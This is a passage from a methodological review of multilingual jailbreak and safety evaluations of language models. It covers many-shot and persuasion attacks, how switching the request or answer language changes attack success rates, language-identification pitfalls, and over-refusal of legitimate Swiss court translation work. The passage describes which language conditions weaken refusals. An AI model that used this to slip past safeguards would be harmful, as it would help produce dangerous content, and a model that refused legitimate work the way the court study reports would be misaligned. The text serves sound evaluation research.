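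But Kim and colleagues' main experiments also put a malicious instruction at the top of the prompt, designed to weaken refusals. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The harmless examples may therefore have strengthened the malicious instruction without being an attack themselves. Prompt length could still matter in a small test, because with the malicious instructions the first weak point appeared at only 512 to 1,024 tokens, which a handful of demonstrations could easily reach.

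Addagada's results also show that examples with harmless content aren't necessarily safe. All five items in that attack were harmless, and the English ASR still rose from under 7% to at least 80%, although the disguise probably caused most of the increase.

The effect of demonstrations may also depend on whether they are entered as earlier turns of a conversation or pasted into one message. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) studied prompts with dozens of examples of an assistant misbehaving, which often overrode the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B. The attack stopped working on three of four datasets when the attacker had to make up substitutes for the model's own markers for user and assistant turns. Further training on such attacks nearly eliminated successes even with the real markers.

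### When a refusal drops the pattern

Another of Dai and Patel's experiments is relevant to language, although they didn't vary the language. They started every demonstrated answer with the same phrase and checked whether the models copied it. Llama-3.1-8B copied a neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals. When the opening signalled willingness to help, Gemma-4-31B copied it in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals.

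If models treat a demonstrated language as they treat a demonstrated phrase, some of them will give harmful answers in Swahili and refusals in English. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, helps with 20 in Swahili, refuses 30 in Swahili and refuses 50 in English. The ASR is 20%. An evaluator who discards the English answers, all of which are refusals, will report 20 out of 50, or 40%. Nobody seems to have tested whether language behaves this way, but it would be easy to check whether refusals are in the target language less often than other answers.

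### A control with harmless demonstrations

The way to separate the effects is to send the same harmful requests, in the target language and with the same instruction about the answer, under three conditions:

- no demonstrations
- harmless demonstrations in English
- the same harmless demonstrations translated into the target language

Suppose the attack success rates are 5%, 20% and 28%, to use invented numbers. An evaluator with only the first and third conditions might attribute the whole 23-point rise to the model writing in Swahili. The middle condition shows that 15 of those points come from having demonstrations at all, and 8 from the language they are in.

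Even the 8 points need some care, because English demonstrations may lead the model to answer in English more often, much as a demonstration in another language seems to have led Command R to answer in Chinese less often. The second and third conditions would then differ in how many answers were in Swahili as well as in what the model had read beforehand. Reporting the in-language rate for each condition shows this difference, and a firm instruction about the answer language should reduce it.

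Translation also changes length. The same text usually takes more tokens in Swahili or Hindi than in English, because models tend to split less familiar languages into smaller pieces. If length matters as much as Kim and colleagues think, the English demonstrations need harmless padding to match. An evaluator with room for a fourth condition could replace the demonstrations with ordinary Swahili prose of equal length, which would help separate the effect of Swahili text from the effect of examples in which an assistant complies.

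The test also has to be large enough. With 100 requests per condition, the margin of error on the difference between 20% and 28% is about plus or minus 12 points, so the 8-point difference could be due to chance. If the conditions are treated as independent samples, each needs about 440 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Using the same requests in every condition and comparing the answers request by request will usually reduce that number. Addagada's pilot used 30 requests per condition, which is enough to detect only very large effects.

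No published study appears to have run this control in a natural language. Dai and Patel varied how many harmless demonstrations a model saw, but not their language. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) come closest in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They changed the required answer language while keeping the request in English, which is the separation missing from *Tongue-Tied*, but they used an instruction rather than demonstrations. Until someone combines the two designs, evaluators who use target-language demonstrations will have to run the control as part of their test.

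## Separating the language of the request from the language of the answer

Most multilingual safety tests translate the request but don't specify the language of the answer. If the harm rate goes up, the cause could be the language of the request or the language of the answer. The experiment with Claude and the invented script has this problem because the request and the answer changed together.

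A test has up to three parts that can each be in English or the target language: the request, any supporting text (such as a web page or a document to summarize), and the answer. With all three, there are eight combinations. A test that only compares all English with all Swahili covers two of them, so it can't show which part's change of language affected the result.

Without supporting text there are four combinations, with harm rates A to D:

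| | English answer | Target-language answer |
|---|---|---|
| English request | A | B |
| Target-language request | C | D |

The effect of the answer's language is the harm rate with a target-language answer minus the harm rate with an English answer, with the request held fixed:

answer effect = B − A for English requests, or D − C for target-language requests

Suppose the harm rate is 5% for English requests answered in English, 12% for English requests answered in Swahili, 15% for Swahili requests answered in English, and 20% for Swahili requests answered in Swahili. Switching both the request and the answer from English to Swahili raises the harm rate by 15 points. But requiring a Swahili answer adds only 7 points when the request is in English and 5 when it is in Swahili, so most of the rise comes from the language of the request.

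The two answer effects can differ in size and even in sign. An evaluator who wants to know how a model treats Swahili speakers needs D − C, because Swahili speakers will mostly write in Swahili. Both conditions need an instruction about the answer's language, and the two instructions should differ only in the language they name. Otherwise the contrast also includes the effect of adding an instruction.

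### A retrieval test that changes one language at a time

Nawal and colleagues have probably come closest to this design. They gave models that can fetch web pages 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that directly helps with the harmful task. The model first decided whether to call the retrieval tool. If it did, it received a stored copy of the page and wrote an answer, which GPT-4o scored for harm. The researchers measured whether the model fetched the page separately from whether it then refused, in ten models and seven languages (English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole).

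The language of the request had a large effect on whether the models fetched the page. They called the tool for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and for 67.4% on average in the other six languages. Four closed models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Claude models) fetched the page for about 95% of harmless summary requests in both English and Igbo, while their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. A general tendency to use tools more often outside English therefore doesn't fully explain the increase.

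Translation itself may cause some of this rise. Nawal and colleagues translated the foreign-language requests back into English, and the closed models still called the tool more often than they had for the original English. The rate was 50.0% for requests translated through Igbo and 45.6% for those translated through Chinese. Requests in Chinese had a rate of 44.0%, so changes in wording may explain all of the small rise in Chinese. Any evaluator can add this check with one more round of translation.

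Once the closed models had fetched the page, translating the request also raised the harm rate, from 46.5% in English to an average of 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi. But the language of the answers changed too, with only 5.8% still in English. Translating the request is the usual design, and its result mixes the effect of the request's language with the effect of the answer's language.

Translating only the page made no consistent difference. Harm fell by an average of 0.9 points in four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and by 3.1 points in the four closed ones. At least 82% of the answers in each group stayed in English, so this condition mostly tests whether a foreign-language page can mislead a model, and provides little evidence about what happens when the model writes in a foreign language.

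To isolate the answer, the researchers kept the request in English and the page in translation, then told the models to answer only in English or only in the page's language. These are the harm rates in per cent, counting only requests for which a model fetched the page under both instructions:

| Models | Page language | Matched calls | English answer required | Page-language answer required | Difference in points |
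|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed | Chinese, Hindi | 757 | 51.9 | 64.2 | +12.3 |
| Four closed | Igbo, Swahili | 691 | 48.5 | 49.9 | +1.4 |
| Two open, 27–31 billion parameters | Chinese, Hindi | 320 | 53.8 | 66.3 | +12.5 |
| Two open, 27–31 billion parameters | Igbo, Swahili | 260 | 60.0 | 59.2 | −0.8 |
| Four open, 3–14 billion parameters | Chinese, Hindi | 548 | 81.4 | 79.6 | −1.8 |
| Four open, 3–14 billion parameters | Igbo, Swahili | 543 | 78.6 | 65.4 | −13.3 |

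Across all four languages, harm for the closed models rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly in Chinese and Hindi. Harm still rose by 5.9 to 9.6 points when any one model was left out, and the rise also appeared with a second judge.

Several of the other rows depend heavily on a single model. GPT-4.1's harm rate fell by 21.7 points in Swahili. Without it, the closed models' small rise in Igbo and Swahili would have been 9.2 points. Qwen-3.5-27B in Chinese accounts for 70% of the rise in the third row. The large drop in the last row comes from Qwen-2.5-3B, and the other three small models together show no clear change.

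For the closed models in Chinese and Hindi, the 12-point effect of the answer's language is more than half of the roughly 21-point rise from translating the request. Much of what looks like a weakness with Chinese requests might therefore be a weakness with Chinese answers. But the two effects aren't necessarily additive, and the page was in English in one experiment and translated in the other.

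The page's language is another problem because it always matched the required foreign language, so a model answering in Chinese could copy Chinese text, while a model answering in English had to translate it. Copying matters because 80 of the 296 requests ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The published rates imply that these requests made up about half of the closed models' calls when the request and page were in English. Among requests that the closed models had understood in a separate test, leaving out the copyright requests cut the rise for Chinese and Hindi in the request-language experiment from about 22 points to 12. The effect of the answer language on more dangerous requests could therefore be smaller than 12 points. Keeping the page in English while requiring a Chinese answer would show how much copying contributes.

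The experiment also never combined a target-language request with a required answer language. It estimates B − A, with a translated page added, but not D − C.

### Why the calls have to match

The prompt specified the answer's language before the model decided whether to fetch the page, and this affected the decision. The closed models produced 1,914 answers that the judge could score when told to answer in English, and 1,602 when told to answer in the page's language. A direct comparison of the two harm rates would therefore compare different sets of requests.

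Without matching, the measured effect would nearly double. The share of harmful answers rises from 43.5% in the English condition to 57.4%, a difference of 13.9 points, compared with 7.1 points on the 1,448 matched calls. The published figures imply that only about 22% of the 466 English-condition answers without a match were harmful. Including them lowers the English rate for reasons unrelated to how a model answers the same request in two languages.

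In the matched calls, 183 answers went from harmless to harmful when the required language changed from English to the page's language. The 7.1-point increase is a net change of 103 answers out of 1,448, so 80 must have gone from harmful to harmless.

Matching limits the result to requests for which the model fetched the page under both instructions. These may be milder than the rest, or easier to mistake for ordinary research. An evaluator can avoid this problem by putting the page directly into the prompt, or by giving the language instruction only after the model has fetched the page. In a test without tools, every request gets an answer in both conditions, so matching means using the same requests. But if the evaluator discards answers in the wrong language, the two conditions may lose different requests and no longer match.

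### The opposite result in Punjabi

The Punjabi experiment by Mondal and colleagues, described earlier, had the opposite result. Requiring English answers to requests about illegal activity raised the ASR from 68.89% to 82.22%, so the answer effect was about −13 points.

They don't name the model or give the number of requests in this experiment, but their other results make both fairly clear. Of the five models in the main study, only Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, had an ASR of 68.89% on these requests. The benchmark has 30 questions per harm category, each rewritten once with each of six persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority or appealing to logic, which makes 180 prompts. The two rates therefore correspond to 124 and 148 successes.

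Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 5 to 22 points. This range is only a rough guide, because the prompts all draw on the same 30 questions and the samples are therefore not independent. But the ASR rose for all six techniques, by 3 to 23 points.

The baseline, however, left the model free to choose the language of its answer, so the answers were not necessarily in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues show an example of a model answering a Punjabi request in Telugu. If some of the baseline answers were in English, the true gap between Punjabi and English answers could be larger. For example, if a fifth were in English and were as harmful as the answers with English required, the rest would have an ASR of about 66%, and the gap would be nearly 17 points. The English condition also added an English sentence to the Punjabi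 prompt, while the baseline added nothing equivalent.

Mondal and colleagues' breakdown of scores only partly supports their view that weak Punjabi hid the harm. Across all ten harm categories, Gemma3-4B had an ASR of 81.7% in Bengali and 64.0% in Punjabi, a gap of nearly 18 points. Vague or incomplete answers account for only about 7 points of that gap, though they should account for most of it if weak Punjabi were the main cause. The other 10.5 points come from answers that the judge scored as explicit refusals.

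The explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B better. It refused only 3.4% of the Punjabi requests, but 24.6% of its answers gave incomplete harmful help, compared with 8.2% in Hindi. So weak language skills can hide harm, but for the model that Mondal and colleagues seem to have used, a real difference in refusals may be at least as important. The judge could also have mistaken muddled answers for refusals. Comparing the full range of scores with and without the English instruction would help separate these possibilities.

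### Refusals of legitimate work in a Swiss court

Harmful requests make it hard to separate safety from ability, because a weak answer and a refusal both lower the harm rate. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, avoid this problem by counting refusals of work that a model should do. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries, and its criminal cases contain descriptions of violence and sexual abuse that can trigger a model's safety training.

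The researchers took 100 such passages from public rulings and prepared each one in German, French, Italian and English. They then varied the language of the passage, the language of the instruction and the language of the output, though the instruction was always in one of the other two languages. This produced 5,200 prompts, which they sent three times each to five open models. These are the refusal rates for translation, in per cent, for the two models that refused often enough to compare:

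| Model | German output | French output | Italian output | English output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

Asking Llama for French instead of German raised its odds of refusing more than sevenfold, with the content and input language held fixed. Each refusal rate comes from 1,800 answers. Poor French is unlikely to be the reason, since French is one of the best-resourced languages after English. So the language of the answer can affect refusals even when the model writes that language well.

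The refusal rates also count against the idea that English text in an answer triggers refusals. GPT-OSS refused least when it had to write English, and Llama refused much more often in French than in English. But some models added warnings more often in English. Gemma 4 31B hardly ever refused, but it added warnings to 41.2% of its English translations and 20% to 24% of the others. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, showed a similar pattern.

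Wuhrmann and colleagues conclude that which language a model is sensitive to depends on how its developers trained it. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests models on requests that would shift power, likewise reports that models differ in which languages they are biased towards. The effect of answering in French on one model is therefore weak evidence of the effect of answering in Italian, or of the effect on another model.

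Writing the instruction in the language of the passage, instead of the language of the output, also multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. About 27% of the variation in whether Llama refused or added a warning was due to chance, because the same prompt could produce different results when sent again. An evaluator who doesn't set the temperature to 0 should send each request several times, or random variation will make differences between the language conditions harder to detect.

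### Which part of the request is in another language?

"The language of the request" can mean the language of its command or the language of its subject. In "write out a recipe for pilau", the command is "write out a recipe" and the subject is "pilau". Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split harmful requests this way and translated the command and the harmful content separately into Chinese or Spanish, leaving the few connecting words in English. They analysed 190 requests that passed their checks on the split and the translation.

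Their main measure is the refusal rate with only the command translated, minus the refusal rate with only the harmful content translated:

| Model | Refusal rate, all English (%) | Difference, Spanish (points) | Difference, Chinese (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 97.4 | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4 | +13.7 | +2.6 |

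A positive number means that translating the harmful content weakened refusals more than translating the command did. Only Mistral's Spanish result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues treat that result as exploratory because they added Mistral after seeing the first two models' results. But the effect is large. Mistral gave unsafe help with 11.1% of requests in English, 11.6% when the command was in Spanish and 22.6% when the harmful content was in Spanish.

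This suggests that Mistral had trouble recognizing the harm in Spanish, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause. The harmful content was longer than the command, so translating it also put more foreign text in the prompt. The experiment also didn't control the language of the answer, so some of the effect could come from Mistral answering in Spanish.

The safest approach for an evaluator is to translate the whole request and treat a mixed-language prompt as a separate condition. The instruction about the answer should be in the same language in both conditions, whichever language the evaluator chooses. In the Punjabi experiment, only one of the two conditions mixed languages.

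### What could explain the opposite signs

Nawal and colleagues found more harm in Chinese and Hindi answers than in English ones, while Mondal and colleagues found less harm when the model was free to answer in Punjabi. Both findings could be right because the studies differ in many ways.

The models' ability is one likely reason. Gemma3-4B is close in size to Nawal and colleagues' small models, whose harm rate also fell when they had to write Igbo or Swahili. Most of that fall came from Qwen-2.5-3B, which in a separate test could state the goal of only 3.7% of the Igbo requests and 8.1% of the Swahili ones. But ability can't be the whole explanation. The other three small models showed no overall fall, even though one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, understood only 18.5% of the Igbo requests. GPT-4.1 understood 95.9% of the Swahili requests but still had the largest fall in Swahili among the closed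 models.

The type of attack may matter as much. When Mondal and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B harmful questions without persuasion, the ASR was 27% in English and above 60% in Punjabi. With persuasion, the average ASR over all five models was 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi. The figures cover different sets of models, and the language of the answer wasn't fixed, but they suggest that persuasion removes much of the protection that English offers. The remaining difference would then depend mostly on how well a model writes each language, which favours English. Addagada's attack also succeeded less often outside English, which fits this pattern.

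The number of turns in the conversation could have a similar influence. *PowerBench* cites a study that found a significant effect of language on harmful output in multi-turn conversations but not in single requests.

A third possible explanation is that models give more harmful answers when the language of the answer differs from that of the request. Nawal and colleagues used English requests and found more harm in Chinese and Hindi answers, while Mondal and colleagues used Punjabi requests and found more harm in English answers. A model may treat a request for an answer in another language partly as a translation exercise, or its safety training may have contained few examples of refusing in one language what someone had asked in another.

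Other results count against this third explanation. Addagada's prompts were in English, and a different answer language usually lowered the ASR. Puttaparthi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer previously refused questions in a different language, and very few of these attempts worked.

The four combinations in the table at the start of this section could separate these explanations, because they predict different signs for the answer effect:

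| Explanation | English request (B − A) | Target-language request (D − C) |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the target language badly | Negative | Negative |
| Refusals are weaker in target-language answers | Positive | Positive |
| A mismatch between request and answer weakens refusals | Positive | Negative |

None of the four studies tested all four combinations with harmful requests. Testing them with each request in both plain and persuasive form would also show whether the attack changes the sign of the effect, and adding a second model that writes the target language well would help show how ability affects the results. With 200 requests, this design would produce 3,200 answers. An evaluator who can run only two conditions should choose C and D, since they keep the request in the language that the model's users will write in.

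## Checking which language the model answered in

Models don't always answer in the language they are told to use, even when that language is English. When Nawal and colleagues required English answers about web pages in Igbo or Swahili, their four smallest models wrote only 81.7% of the answers in English. An evaluator therefore has to check the language of the answers in every condition, including the English one.

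A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Run a language-identification program on each line of the answer.
2. Check the script, meaning the share of letters that belong to the target language's writing system.
3. Send short answers, mixed answers and any on which the first two steps disagree to someone who speaks the language.
4. Record the language of the answer before anyone judges whether it is harmful.

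A language-identification program should be given only the answer, without code, web addresses or the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues split each answer at its line breaks and ran Lingua, which covers 75 languages. They used fastText for text that Lingua couldn't identify.

A single label for the whole answer would hide mixtures of languages. Vij and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions, in languages including Telugu and Swahili. Suppose the warning is in English and the instructions are in Telugu. This answer would fail under the line-level pass rate because of its English line, but a safety evaluator should probably count it as Telugu because the harmful part is in that language. It helps to give mixed answers their own label and note which language the refusal or the help is in.

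The script check is quick and catches some errors that a test for English misses, such as the Punjabi request that a model answered in Telugu. It can't tell Spanish from English, or Hindi from Marathi, because each pair shares a script. It also needs a sensible threshold. Nawal and colleagues counted an answer as non-English if at least 1% of its characters were in the Chinese or Hindi script, so an English answer of 1,000 characters with ten Chinese ones would count as non-English. That threshold may be enough to find answers entirely in English, but it doesn't show that the other answers are in Chinese.

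Many evaluators translate answers into English before judging them, which erases the evidence of which language the model used, so it matters that the language is recorded first. Recording it first also keeps the verdict from influencing the language label in doubtful cases, since someone who knows that an answer counts as a successful attack may be more willing to call a half-English answer Swahili.

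The speaker should also read a random sample of the answers that looked fine. If a sample of 60 contains no mistakes, the error rate among all the answers that looked fine is probably below about 5%.

### Where automatic identification fails

The usual score for a language-identification program is F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It is high only if the program finds most of the text in a language and rarely applies that language's label to other text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight programs on web text in 109 languages that volunteers had labelled by hand, mostly line by line. GlotLID, one of the programs with the widest coverage, averaged 68.6 on this web text across the languages it covers, compared with 96.5 on professionally translated sentences. The two tests cover different languages, so the type of text may not explain the whole gap.

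The researchers also compared seven of the programs on their combined test sets, using 76 languages that all seven cover. GlotLID had the best F1 (91.6), and its false positive rate, the share of text in other languages that it wrongly labeled as a given language, was about 0.1%. CLD3, an older program from Google, had an F1 of 61.6 and a false positive rate of 1.4%.

Language identification should be fairly reliable on a fluent Korean answer, which is more like a translated sentence than a web page. It is less reliable in low-resource languages, even on clean text. In *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025), GlotLID scored 99.7 on translated sentences in the six best-resourced languages and 87.1 in the 13 with the fewest resources. *ConLID* (2025) found that most errors assign text to a language with more resources than the true one. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a program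 to remove stray English from their data, they had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho and three other languages because the program mistook them for English too often. A model that answers properly in Shona could therefore seem to be ignoring its instructions.

A large language model isn't a safe substitute for a dedicated language identifier. On the African languages in the comparison, GPT-5 had an F1 of 66.6 and GlotLID had 90.6. Part of GlotLID's lead may come from training on some of the religious texts in the test data, and newer models may do better than GPT-5. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't rely on the model that judges harm to identify the language as well.

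Short answers are a particular problem for safety tests because refusals are often short. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines of under ten characters because they considered language identification meaningless on them. Nawal and colleagues counted answers of under 15 characters as non-English unless the script check had already classified them. That rule would count "I can't help.", which has 13 characters, as non-English. This probably made little difference to their results, because most answers about a web page are longer. In a test with many short refusals, it could wrongly count many English answers as successes for the language instruction.

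Even people find it hard to tell related languages apart. "Maaf, saya tidak dapat membantu" ("Sorry, I can't help") is correct in both Malay and Indonesian, and Vij and colleagues found Malay answers that drifted into similar languages. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected short sentences that native speakers or advanced students had accepted as correct in two related languages. GlotLID labelled 97% of the sentences that work in both Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese, so someone testing Galician could get a very low in-language rate from good answers. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance which labels to accept, both for related languages and for varieties of one language. In *CommonLID*, 3.2% of the lines that several people had labelled received conflicting labels, and over half of those conflicts were between kinds of Arabic.

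Most of the programs fail completely on romanized text, which spells a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script. Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian, Bulgarian and Macedonian text to Latin letters, and fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all scored zero. They didn't test romanized Hindi or Arabic, but an answer in either would also fail the script check. A speaker of the language can easily recognize romanized text. Romanized answers should get their own label because the script itself may affect safety. When Nawal and colleagues converted harmful Hindi requests to Latin letters, the four closed models they tested fetched the harmful page 69.7% of the time, up from 43.4%.

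Languages are hardest to identify when they are mixed within a line. Ojo and colleagues gave language identification programs sentences that each mixed two languages, and checked whether the program's two most likely labels were the right pair. GlotLID got both right for 6.3% of the English–German sentences and none of the English–Hindi ones. The programs more often identified only one of the two languages, and were biased towards dominant ones such as English.

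Running two language-identification programs helps only if the evaluator handles their disagreements well. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, found that combining programs made the labels more accurate but labelled much less text in low-resource languages. In a safety test of a few hundred answers, the evaluator can ask a speaker of the target language to check the answers on which the programs disagree.

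Published averages don't reveal how often a program confuses Swahili with English in answers from a particular model. An evaluator can measure this by running the program on harmless answers whose language a speaker has confirmed, then correcting the observed rate:

true in-language rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a program recognizes 90% of Swahili answers and mislabels 2% of the others as Swahili. If it labels 70% of the answers in the safety test as Swahili, the true share is about (70 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 77%. This corrects the total but doesn't identify the mislabelled answers, so it can't replace the speaker. The correction also assumes that the program does as well on refusals as on harmless answers, which may not be true when the refusals are short.

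### Addagada's check

Addagada used script and automatic language identification to check 222 answers from the two Gemini models, and found that 76.6% were in the requested language. The rate was 90% for Hindi, 73% for Arabic and 67% for Spanish.

Most of the answers in the wrong language seem to come from one model on one set of requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered between 78% and 89% of the Spanish and Arabic financial items in English. The pilot had 222 answers across twelve non-English conditions, or about 18 per condition. If these two conditions were of average size, they accounted for about 30 of the 52 answers in the wrong language, and about 88% of answers in the other ten conditions were in the right language. The overall rate of 76.6% is therefore a poor summary of either group.

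Addagada doesn't say which answers went into the check. Their number fits the second run better than the main run. The second run had 240 requests in the non-English conditions (20 per condition), and the main run had 360. If the check used the second run, the language rates and the main success rates come from different answers.

The paper also reports language and success separately, without giving the number of successful answers that were in the requested language. Addagada interprets the English answers as deflections and the language instruction as an extra trigger for refusal. The published percentages allow a rough test of this interpretation.

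### What two separate percentages can show

The in-language rate and the ASR over all answers, whatever their language, are easy to confuse with two other rates:

joint rate = harmful answers in the target language ÷ all answers

ASR among in-language answers = joint rate ÷ in-language rate

The joint rate is the one that needs both labels for the same answer. Without it, the other figures only set limits:

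joint rate ≥ ASR over all answers + in-language rate − 1 (or 0, if that is negative)

joint rate ≤ the smaller of the ASR over all answers and the in-language rate

The upper limit holds because an answer counts only if it is both harmful and in the target language. The lower limit is the smallest number of answers that can be both. If 90 of 100 answers are in Hindi and 73 are harmful, at most 10 of the harmful ones can be in another language, so at least 63 must be in Hindi.

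On Arabic financial requests, Flash had an ASR of about 33% and an in-language rate of about 20%. With these rates, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 20%. Dividing by the in-language rate gives an ASR among Arabic answers of anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the overall ASR doesn't show how safe the model is when it writes Arabic.

Flash's ASR on general requests was 73.3% when a Hindi answer was required, and 90% of answers across both models and both sets of requests were in Hindi. If that 90% rate also applies to Flash's general requests, the joint rate must be between 63.3% and 73.3%, so the ASR among Hindi answers is between about 70% and 81%. That range is narrower than the sampling error, since Addagada's 95% interval for the 73.3% runs from about 56% to 86%.

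A high in-language rate is less reassuring when few answers are harmful. With an ASR of 5% and an in-language rate of 90%, the ASR among in-language answers could be anywhere from zero to 5.6%. It would be zero if all the harmful answers were among the 10% in the wrong language. Newer models often have an ASR this low.

The same reasoning can test Addagada's explanation. In the main run, Flash gave harmful answers to 62.1% of the financial requests that called for Spanish. If 78% of its answers were in English, at most 22% were in Spanish, so at least 40% of all its answers were both harmful and in English. At least half of the English answers were therefore harmful, or at least 57% if 89% of all answers were in English. So most of the English answers in this condition can't have been refusals or deflections.

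For Spanish, at least a fifth of the English answers were probably harmless, even if every harmful answer was in English. When the attack called for English answers to the same requests, all of the answers were harmful. For Arabic, where the ASR was 33.3%, at least 57% of the English answers must have been harmless, so Addagada's explanation fits Arabic much better than Spanish. These estimates hold only if the language rates from the check also apply to the main run, and each condition had only about 30 answers.

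### How to count answers in the wrong language

An evaluator who has both labels still has to decide how to treat answers in the wrong language. The evaluator can drop these answers and report the ASR among the rest, count them as failed attacks, which makes the joint rate the main result, or report them separately.

These choices can reverse a comparison between two models. The invented results below are for 100 harmful requests in Swahili, with an instruction to answer in Swahili:

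| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in Swahili | 18 | 24 |
| Other answers in Swahili | 27 | 66 |
| Harmful answers in English | 0 | 6 |
| Other answers in English | 55 | 4 |
| ASR over all answers | 18% | 30% |
| ASR if English answers are dropped | 40% | 27% |
| ASR if English answers count as failed attacks | 18% | 24% |

Model A looks more dangerous than Model B only if the evaluator drops the English answers, because 55 of its refusals go with them. In general, dropping answers changes the odds of harm like this:

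odds among in-language answers = odds among all answers × (share of harmful answers in the target language ÷ share of other answers in the target language)

All of Model A's harmful answers are in Swahili, but only 33% of its harmless ones are, so dropping the answers in other languages roughly triples the odds that an answer is harmful. Dropping them leaves the result unchanged only if harmful and harmless answers are equally likely to be in the target language. If harmful answers are more often in English than harmless ones, as with Model B, dropping the English answers makes the model look safer.

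It also shrinks the sample. With 30 requests and 20% of answers in the target language, only six answers remain. If three of those are harmful, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

Counting English answers as failed attacks keeps all the requests and correctly measures how often the model produces harmful help in Swahili. But it treats six harmful English answers from Model B as safe, even though many Swahili speakers read English and anyone else can use a translator.

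Neither figure measures what the ASR would have been if every answer had been in Swahili, which is often what the evaluator most wants to know. If none of the requests answered in English would have produced harmful help in Swahili, the ASR would equal the joint rate. If all of them would have, it would equal the joint rate plus the share of answers in English. The range is therefore 18% to 73% for Model A and 24% to 34% for Model B, and only a stronger constraint on the response language can narrow it.

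Reporting the wrong-language answers separately is the best choice because it lets readers apply whichever rule suits their question. The cross-table should have a row for each language label (target language, mixed, English, another language, unclear) and a column for each verdict (harmful help, refusal, something else), with counts instead of percentages. Each combination of model, set of requests and language condition should have its own table, since a pooled table could hide a case like Flash's financial answers. In Addagada's study, two such tables would have shown how many of the English answers were refusals.

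## Telling refusal from failure to answer

A model that gets a harmful request in Igbo might recognize the harm and decline, or it might misread the request and write a few vague sentences about something else. Either answer keeps the ASR low, so a low ASR in Igbo could mean that the model's safety training works in Igbo, that the model can barely use the language, or a mixture of the two.

The difference matters because a model that fails to help with a harmful request only due to poor Igbo may start helping once its developers improve its Igbo, even if they don't change its safety training.

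### The harmfulness curse and the relevance curse

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) introduced the first well-known labels for the distinction between refusing and failing to answer in *The Language Barrier*. They translated harmful English requests into nine high-resource languages, such as French and Turkish, and nine low-resource ones, such as Hausa and Urdu, and sent them to GPT-4. They then translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 classify them. "Harmless" meant that the model had recognized the malicious intent and refused, while "irrelevant" meant that the answer was nonsense or didn't address the instruction.

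The "harmfulness curse" is that models give more harmful answers in low-resource languages, and the "relevance curse" is that they also give more irrelevant ones. Shen and colleagues measured them like this:

harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful answers + harmless answers)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant answers ÷ all answers)

In the high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate was between 0% and 2% and its following rate was at least 98%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38% and the following rate from 65% to 82%. The low-resource figures in the paper's table average about 30% and 74%, but the introduction gives 35% and 80%.

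The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it can rank languages differently from an ASR over all requests. In Kamba, a Kenyan language, 35% of GPT-4's answers were irrelevant and 28% of the rest were harmful, so the ASR was about 18%. In Armenian, the harmful rate was slightly lower (26%), but the ASR was higher (about 21%) because GPT-4 gave fewer irrelevant answers.

Llama2-chat shows a much larger reversal. Its harmful rate averaged 35.6% in five high-resource languages and 57.0% in five low-resource ones, while its following rate fell from 90.8% to 36.8%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough ASR of 32% in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones. Someone who saw only the ASR would conclude that the model was safer in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo than in high-resource ones such as English and French, even though more than half of its relevant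 answers in the low-resource languages were harmful.

GPT-4 and Llama2-chat are long out of date. The experiment also used one fairly small translation program to translate the requests and to translate the answers back, so some "irrelevant" answers may have been sensible replies to a garbled request, or sensible replies garbled in translation.

### Four labels

With only three labels, it isn't clear where to put an answer like "Sorry, my Igbo isn't good enough for this." Nawal and colleagues give that kind of answer its own label. Suppose someone asks a model how to launder money:

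| Label | What the model does | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Rejects the task as harmful, or steers towards something safe | "I can't help anyone hide where money came from." |
| Language deflection | Declines because of difficulty with the language | "I don't understand enough Igbo. Could you ask in English?" |
| Realization failure | Gives a generic, mistaken or incoherent answer | An explanation of how to use a washing machine |
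| Harmful help | Gives some or all of what the request asked for | Advice that would help with the crime |

A harm judge that can only choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" will treat the first three answers alike.

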